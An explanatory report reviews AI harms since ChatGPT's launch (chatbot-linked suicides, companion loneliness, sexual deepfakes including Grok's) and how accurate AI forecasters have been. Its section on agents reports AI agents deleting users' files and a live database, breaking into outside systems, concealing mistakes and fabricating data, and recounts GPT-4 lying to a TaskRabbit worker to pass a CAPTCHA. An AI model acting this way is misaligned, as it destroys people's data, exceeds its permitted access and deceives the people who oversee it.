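A public warning about chatbots and suicide came within four months of ChatGPT's launch. In late March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot named Eliza, mostly about his fears for the climate. His widow said he would still be alive without the chatbot. Eliza ran on the Chai app, which used an open model rather than ChatGPT. The story appeared during the first wave of coverage of the open letter about superhuman machines and got much less attention than the letter.

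In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after growing attached to an invented character he chatted with on Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google that October, and both agreed to settle in January 2026.

Matthew and Maria Raine, a California couple, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of his messages but nobody intervened. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over long exchanges, and Adam had been talking to ChatGPT for months.

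A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI set out its plans for the next 120 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It would strengthen protections for teenagers, let people add trusted contacts, and move conversations that show acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which it says apply safety rules more consistently. That November, seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI on a single day, four of them over suicides.

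Atherton's lists of incidents also include a Florida man whose delusions Google's Gemini reportedly reinforced before his suicide in October 2025, and a user who spent more than 20 hours a week with a ChatGPT "boyfriend" and grieved when the chatbot lost track of their earlier conversation. In some cases the danger was to other people. ChatGPT had reportedly flagged violent chats before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, but OpenAI allegedly did not alert the police.

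### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimate of scale. The head counts below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The last two columns show how often two versions of GPT-5 met OpenAI's own standard in difficult test conversations.

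| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Earlier GPT-5 | October 2025 GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI picked the test conversations because models tend to fail them, so the scores don't describe ordinary chats. Even so, the earlier version met the company's standard in only about a quarter of the hard conversations about mental health. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who judged the same replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

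The reported percentages of users are also uncertain because these conversations are so rare. If the detection software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would equal 0.05% of users, most of the 0.07% that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly.

These figures count people in crisis who use ChatGPT, not people it has harmed. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical, around 1,400 of them would die by suicide in an average week even if the chatbot had no effect. We can't tell from a few dozen lawsuits whether the real number is higher or lower. Chatbots may also prevent some deaths. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

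Transcripts are better evidence about single cases. A judge can read what a chatbot wrote to someone and decide whether a careful company would have allowed it. It is much harder to establish what that person would have done without the chatbot.

### Companions and loneliness

Most people who use a chatbot for company are not close to a crisis. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Opinions of the companions varied a lot by country. Almost half of Australian users rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of Polish users.

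Adults also have social interactions with chatbots. The Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed Americans who use the internet and found that 27% had done so. In France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 have discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026).

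Young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the chatbot, the chatbot had made them lonelier, or something else explained the link. Upbringing could explain it, for example, because young people without a trusted adult outside the family were much more likely to have no friendships of any kind.

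Studies that follow people over time provide slightly better evidence because they help to show which change came first. One tracked more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for 12 months, along with major events in their lives, and the answer to whether chatbots relieve loneliness was "a pretty clear no", according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). However, the participants still chose how much to chat.

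In a four-week experiment published in 2025, OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to different kinds of voice and text chat. People who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, whatever kind they had. But the experiment randomized only the kind of chat, not the amount, so it can't show whether heavy use caused these outcomes. Settling that question would take a long trial that randomly gives some people a companion and others none.

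### Who saw it coming

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that mostly turned people's statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in a journal editorial that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis.

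In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card covered sycophancy and self-harm separately, but missed the possibility that a chatbot might encourage self-harm because it had learned to agree with users. It put encouragement of self-harm first in its list of harmful content. In a footnote, it described sycophancy as repeating back a user's preferred answer and noted that the tendency could worsen as models grew. It also had a section on overreliance, which was mainly about people trusting wrong answers and losing their skills.

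OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* gave a clearer warning in August 2024. Early testers had written to the model as if to a friend, and one remarked that it was their last day together. OpenAI said it would study emotional reliance further. GPT-4o was the model that became over-agreeable eight months later.

### Sexual images of real people

An image model learns what faces and bodies look like from huge numbers of pictures, so it can add an invented naked body to a real person's holiday photo. Before such models, a convincing fake took time and some photo-editing skill. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude automated this for pictures of women, and its maker withdrew it within days. From August 2022 anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, and run it on a home computer without its safety filter.

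Some websites let people make a fake nude picture of someone with only a photo and a click. The research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. That same month, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys they knew had made and shared fake nude pictures of them. This harm was already happening in ChatGPT's first year, while most of the debate about deepfakes focused on politicians.

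Cases in schools have since become routine. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 includes schools in Texas, Illinois and Tasmania. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, 15% of high-school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. In February 2026, UNICEF estimated from surveys that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. Children may not know about every picture or want to mention it.

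In autumn 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them taken down, found that users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be illegal under British law. The charity identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Some of this material shows real children who have already been abused. Police can also lose time searching for a child who doesn't exist.

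NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. But Bloomberg found that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had detected abuse images in data it collected for training AI. The 2025 total is therefore a poor measure of how many new images people made with AI.

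### Grok and the laws that followed

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photos with requests for Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, checked a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition included people in underwear or swimwear, so many of the pictures were not nudes. The New York Times separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

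Atherton records that some users had Grok sexualise pictures of a woman after she was killed in Minneapolis that January. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. X limited image generation on the site to paying users, then announced wider restrictions.

The Grok episode differs from the earlier cases in a way that matters for prevention, because a large company had made the tool available to hundreds of millions of people and could switch it off. The makers of undressing websites were obscure and easily replaced. X restricted the tool about two weeks after the requests surged, by which time it had generated millions of pictures.

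American law had started to change before the scandal. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Atherton's list includes two prosecutions under the act, of men in New Jersey and Texas accused of publishing AI pornography. Creating such images, or asking someone else to, became an offence in Britain in February 2026. These laws help victims get pictures taken down and let police charge people who make or publish them. They can do less about models that people already have on their own computers.

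Sexual deepfakes were the most foreseeable harm in this group, because people were already making them with earlier tools. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography made without the subject's consent. OpenAI's experts did not consider sexual deepfakes in March 2023 because the company had put GPT-4's image capabilities outside the scope of the system card.

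### Agents that overstep

An agent may already have acted on its mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake is a wrong answer that somebody may or may not believe. Google's programming agent Antigravity reportedly deleted everything on one of a user's drives while trying to clear temporary files, according to Atherton. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly removed a folder with 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. An agent running in the programming tool Cursor reportedly deleted a company's live database when it was supposed to work on a test copy.

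Part of the reason is the number of steps. If an agent has a small chance p of overstepping at each action, and the actions are independent, the chance that it oversteps at least once in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of making a harmful error on each action, any single action is very safe, but the chance of at least one such error over 1,000 actions is about 10%. A person can catch a chatbot's errors by reading every reply, but hardly anyone checks every action an agent takes, because the point of using an agent is not having to.

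Training can also encourage shortcuts. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, and when a task is impossible to do properly, cheating may be the only way to earn the reward. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July 2026, and Anthropic later admitted similar incidents. Both companies blamed small operational mistakes that gave the agents internet access, and assigned problems that were too hard or had no solution.

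In September OpenAI adopted a framework for publishing cases of AI misbehavior. In the first six, which happened during training or testing, agents tried to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data, Forlini reported.

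In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is arguably more worrying than the breach, because a company that takes months to notice or report one intrusion may not know how many others occurred.

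It is hard to say how common this behaviour is. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes, and a company that published nothing would appear to have no incidents. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

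### The agents of 2016 and 2023

Researchers described this problem long before agents could cause it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper led by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, used the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way and nobody told it to protect the vase. The paper also covered "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task.

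The GPT-4 System Card went further than most early commentary by reporting tests of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, to run the tests. In one task, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The testers still found GPT-4 ineffective at running and copying itself independently, though they could not train it for these tasks and did not have the final version.

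The testers were right about GPT-4. They looked for a system that hides from its owners and gathers power, and many of the people who signed the open letter that month had the same kind of system in mind. Most of the incidents in Atherton's list are closer to the example of the robot and the vase, in which an agent does damage while carrying out a routine chore. Some of OpenAI's cases fall in between, since an agent that conceals a mistake makes the mistake harder for people to correct.

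### Why the lists ranked them low

In early 2023 people judged ChatGPT by the text it could write. A teacher could ask for an essay, a police officer for a scam email and a journalist for a false news story, and each could see the danger at once. No single reply would have shown what months of sympathetic replies might do to a lonely teenager. ChatGPT could not make pictures or use a computer then, so the people testing it had no reason to think about the harms those abilities might cause.

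OpenAI's testers also mostly had ill-intentioned users in mind. They tried to make GPT-4 produce something harmful and recorded whether they succeeded. Two years later, the safety tests that could block a launch were still "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", as OpenAI wrote after the sycophancy episode. That approach suits phishing but does not work when the user is the victim, or when an agent does damage for an owner who meant no harm.

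The choice of experts also mattered. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its testers were disproportionately well educated, usually had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies. The panel did not include teenage girls, the most likely targets of fake nudes, or people who spent their evenings talking to Replika.

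A long enough list of risks will mention almost everything, so OpenAI deserves only a little credit for foresight for its footnote about sycophancy, and other people only a little blame for not spotting the problem. In the system card, OpenAI also warned that banks might all rely on GPT-4 and make the same mistakes at once, but this has caused no known crisis. In 2023 it was hard to tell which of these risks would matter. It is fairer to criticize OpenAI for having no pre-release test for sycophancy in April 2025, though it had written about the problem in March 2023 and discussed it internally.

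### Verdict

Nobody predicted the size or timing of any of these harms, so they can be judged only on whether they happened and whether AI caused them.

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case. They have affected at least hundreds of thousands of people, and AI is plainly the cause, because most of the people making them could not have done so before. They have become a bigger problem than the political deepfakes people feared, which have yet to change the result of any known election.

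Chatbots encouraged some vulnerable people in their delusions and despair, and OpenAI has confirmed that its training made ChatGPT too agreeable. It is unclear whether chatbots have raised the number of suicides or psychotic episodes, or how they affect loneliness.

AI agents have overstepped their instructions many times. AI is the direct cause, although people set the tasks and granted access. The known damage is small so far and falls mostly on a few companies and their customers. This is the newest of these harms, and the companies that know most about it have only just begun to publish their findings.

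## How accurate the forecasters were

Few of the people who warned about ChatGPT in 2023 gave a number, so the best evidence on how well people can predict AI comes from forecasting contests and panels. Those forecasters have mostly expected AI to gain new abilities later than it did. There is much less evidence on how well they predict harm, because few questions about harm have reached their deadlines.

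### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies prediction, recruited 169 people for a tournament about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier contests about world events. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had come due when FRI first scored the results.

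The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of the AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
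| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored as a yes-or-no forecast on the Olympiad result, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both far worse than a 50% guess. But all four results depend on how fast language models improve, so the errors are closer to a single mistake than to four independent ones.

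The same people were too hopeful about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So they misjudged which technology would move fast, rather than simply assuming that technology moves slowly.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Neither group beat two very simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Many questions were about rare events that did not occur, which favours a forecaster who expects nothing to happen. Expecting nothing to happen would also have scored well on most of the fears about ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 that came with a date, but very badly on the software's abilities.

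In an earlier contest that ran from 2021 to 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, collected forecasts of benchmark scores. Both AI experts and superforecasters also guessed too low in that contest. By the second year only the AI experts had improved, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

Forecasters don't always guess low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. One participant, who wrote up the results for the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks. Participants were forecasting only one year ahead and had the latest scores, which made their task much easier than forecasting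 three years ahead.

### A monthly panel

Since June 2025 FRI has also run a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In its second survey, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions with prizes offered by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A proof made with AI settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

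That may not count as a miss for anyone who said 10%, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. Many people who gave low forecasts had pointed out that this made the early dates almost impossible. If the question is settled only by the award, the low forecast for 2027 will be right because of the waiting period rather than the difficulty of the mathematics.

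More recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that, by the end of the year, the best AI system would be able to complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

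### Benchmark scores settle, harms seldom do

FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows why abilities are easier to score. Its hardest tier has 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, which is either right or wrong.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, and 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported both the result and the declaration. Four months earlier, traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, had put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026 at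 4% (*What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*).

Even this test needs some judgement. According to the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch raised the amount of text a model could use tenfold in November 2025, then found faults in two of the problems in January 2026 and corrected earlier scores. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems, but its model did no better on those. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, a difference too small to be significant with so few problems.

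Forecasts of harm rarely come with a test like that. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about the chance that AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, against 35% for the public (the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Deaths and damage are easy enough to count, but the cause is harder to establish. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. If a power grid fails after an engineer approves software that AI wrote, people could argue for years about what caused the failure.

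LEAP's question about cybercrime has a better source, the FBI's yearly total of reported losses. The median expert predicted a total of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The total covers all online crime, with or without AI, so even an exact prediction wouldn't show how much of the loss involved AI. The FBI should publish the 2026 total in 2027, but nobody will know which of the two predictions to compare it with until 2030.

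A question's exact wording can exclude an event similar to the one people had in mind. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both.

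In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero, so short-run accuracy could not be used to judge whose fears about the distant future to trust.

### Panics about earlier technology

Many people discounted the warnings of 2023 because they had heard similar ones before. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) traces the same worry through comic books, television, video games and social media.

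The psychologist Amy Orben divides the cycle into four stages. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology, often one that children use. Politicians respond to the alarm, which lets them look tough on an industry, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Their evidence comes too late to guide policy, and by then people are worrying about a newer technology.

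ChatGPT's first year fits the early stages of a technology panic fairly well. School bans came within weeks, followed by a Senate hearing in May and then a rush of studies. But calling an alarm a panic doesn't settle whether it was right. In Orben's account, public concern moves on because a new technology arrives, and research seldom plays much part. Parents stopped worrying about radio although no one had settled Preston's claim. A sceptic who cites radio also has to assume that chatbots are like radio, but unlike a radio, a chatbot can agree with a user's delusions. Orben warns that the past is often too different from the future to predict a new technology's effects.

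Waiting for good evidence is also risky. Orben cites the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harms are clear, people depend on it too much to control it easily. Schools are in roughly that position with chatbots, which most students started using before anybody had measured the long-term effect on learning. Orben thinks some decisions will have to be gambles, but she doesn't conclude that governments should restrict every new technology until its maker proves it safe, since that would also block useful ones.

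### What the people who warned stood to gain

Security companies had the clearest motive to exaggerate in 2023, because fear of hackers sells their products. BlackBerry's survey of IT managers ended with an advertisement, and its headline finding came true only if read loosely. But Check Point, another vendor, described the criminal tools it found fairly and without sensationalism. The bias seems to come less from what vendors' researchers find than from which findings their marketing departments choose for headlines.

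The public blames police agencies more for missing a crime wave than for warning of one that never comes. Their safest choice is therefore to warn early and leave out the date, as Europol did.

Orben complains, in part, that academics can gain funding and prestige from studying whatever alarms the public. But academics also made one of the year's best predictions. In August 2023, a psychiatrist wrote that chatbots might feed delusions, and described how this could happen and who was at risk.

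AI companies have mixed motives when they warn about their products, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. OpenAI's admission at launch that ChatGPT gave false answers, and that this would be hard to fix, went against its own interests and was probably the most accurate warning anyone gave about ChatGPT. Sam Altman's forecast of lost white-collar jobs was much less accurate, as he later conceded. So far, the heads of AI companies have predicted their software's abilities better than its effects on other people.

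A few examples from each group can't show which is the most reliable. In LEAP's larger comparison, Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts. The outliers were the leaders of AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. The average expert on the panel expected only 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the world looked most like the "rapid" scenario. Perhaps chief executives who are raising money have more reason to impress people than survey respondents do.

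Companies can also profit from reassuring people about AI. Good Judgment, for example, sells forecasts by human superforecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to the suggestion that superforecasters were "bullish" about AI beating them on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) forecasting test. The superforecasters' median date for that was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably drawn level by July 2026. Good Judgment still has a case, because drawing level is not the same as beating the superforecasters, and FRI last collected the human forecasts in 2024.

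### A warning from November 2026, rewritten

The NCSC warned in November that Britain must expect an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. The deadline makes this warning more precise than almost anything from 2023, but it still lacks most of the details needed to score it.

| Part | In the warning | In a scorable version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | AI-powered attacks | Cyberattacks in which an AI agent carried out most of the steps |
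| Threshold | Not given | At least one that cuts off an essential service to 10,000 people for six hours |
| Date | Within two years | By 30 November 2028 |
| Source | Not given | A public finding by the NCSC or the industry's regulator |

The warning doesn't include the 10,000 people or the six hours, so whoever scores it has to invent them, and the result depends on the choice. If an attack counts whenever criminals used AI at some point and tried to get into a power company or a bank, the warning may already have come true, given the worldwide campaigns the FBI described in December. If an attack must cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage to count, as in LEAP's question, Britain could suffer several serious attacks without the forecast coming true.

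The warning also lacks a probability. The Straits Times' report uses the word "expect", which isn't on the scale that British intelligence assessors use. If the NCSC meant 95% and no attack comes, the forecast will score 0.90, but if it meant 60%, the score will be only 0.36. A water company might spend very different amounts depending on which probability the NCSC meant.

A serious attack on some part of British infrastructure within two years was a fairly safe forecast even before ChatGPT existed. In June 2024, a ransomware attack on a blood-testing company disrupted several London hospitals without an AI agent. The new claim is that AI will carry out most of the attack, which is also the hardest part to verify. If attackers run an open model on their own computers, no AI company has a record of what it did. The forecast could therefore settle as "no" for lack of proof even if an AI-run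 attack happened, like the one about the North Korean missile launch that the Pentagon never confirmed.

The NCSC would again be judging its own forecast, so a regulator or an independent panel would be a better source, provided it could see the technical evidence. The NCSC also presumably hopes its forecast won't come true, since it issued the warning to get operators to repair their systems. Two years without the predicted harm would therefore show little about whether the forecast was right, unless somebody records from now on which operators made the repairs and how the others fared.
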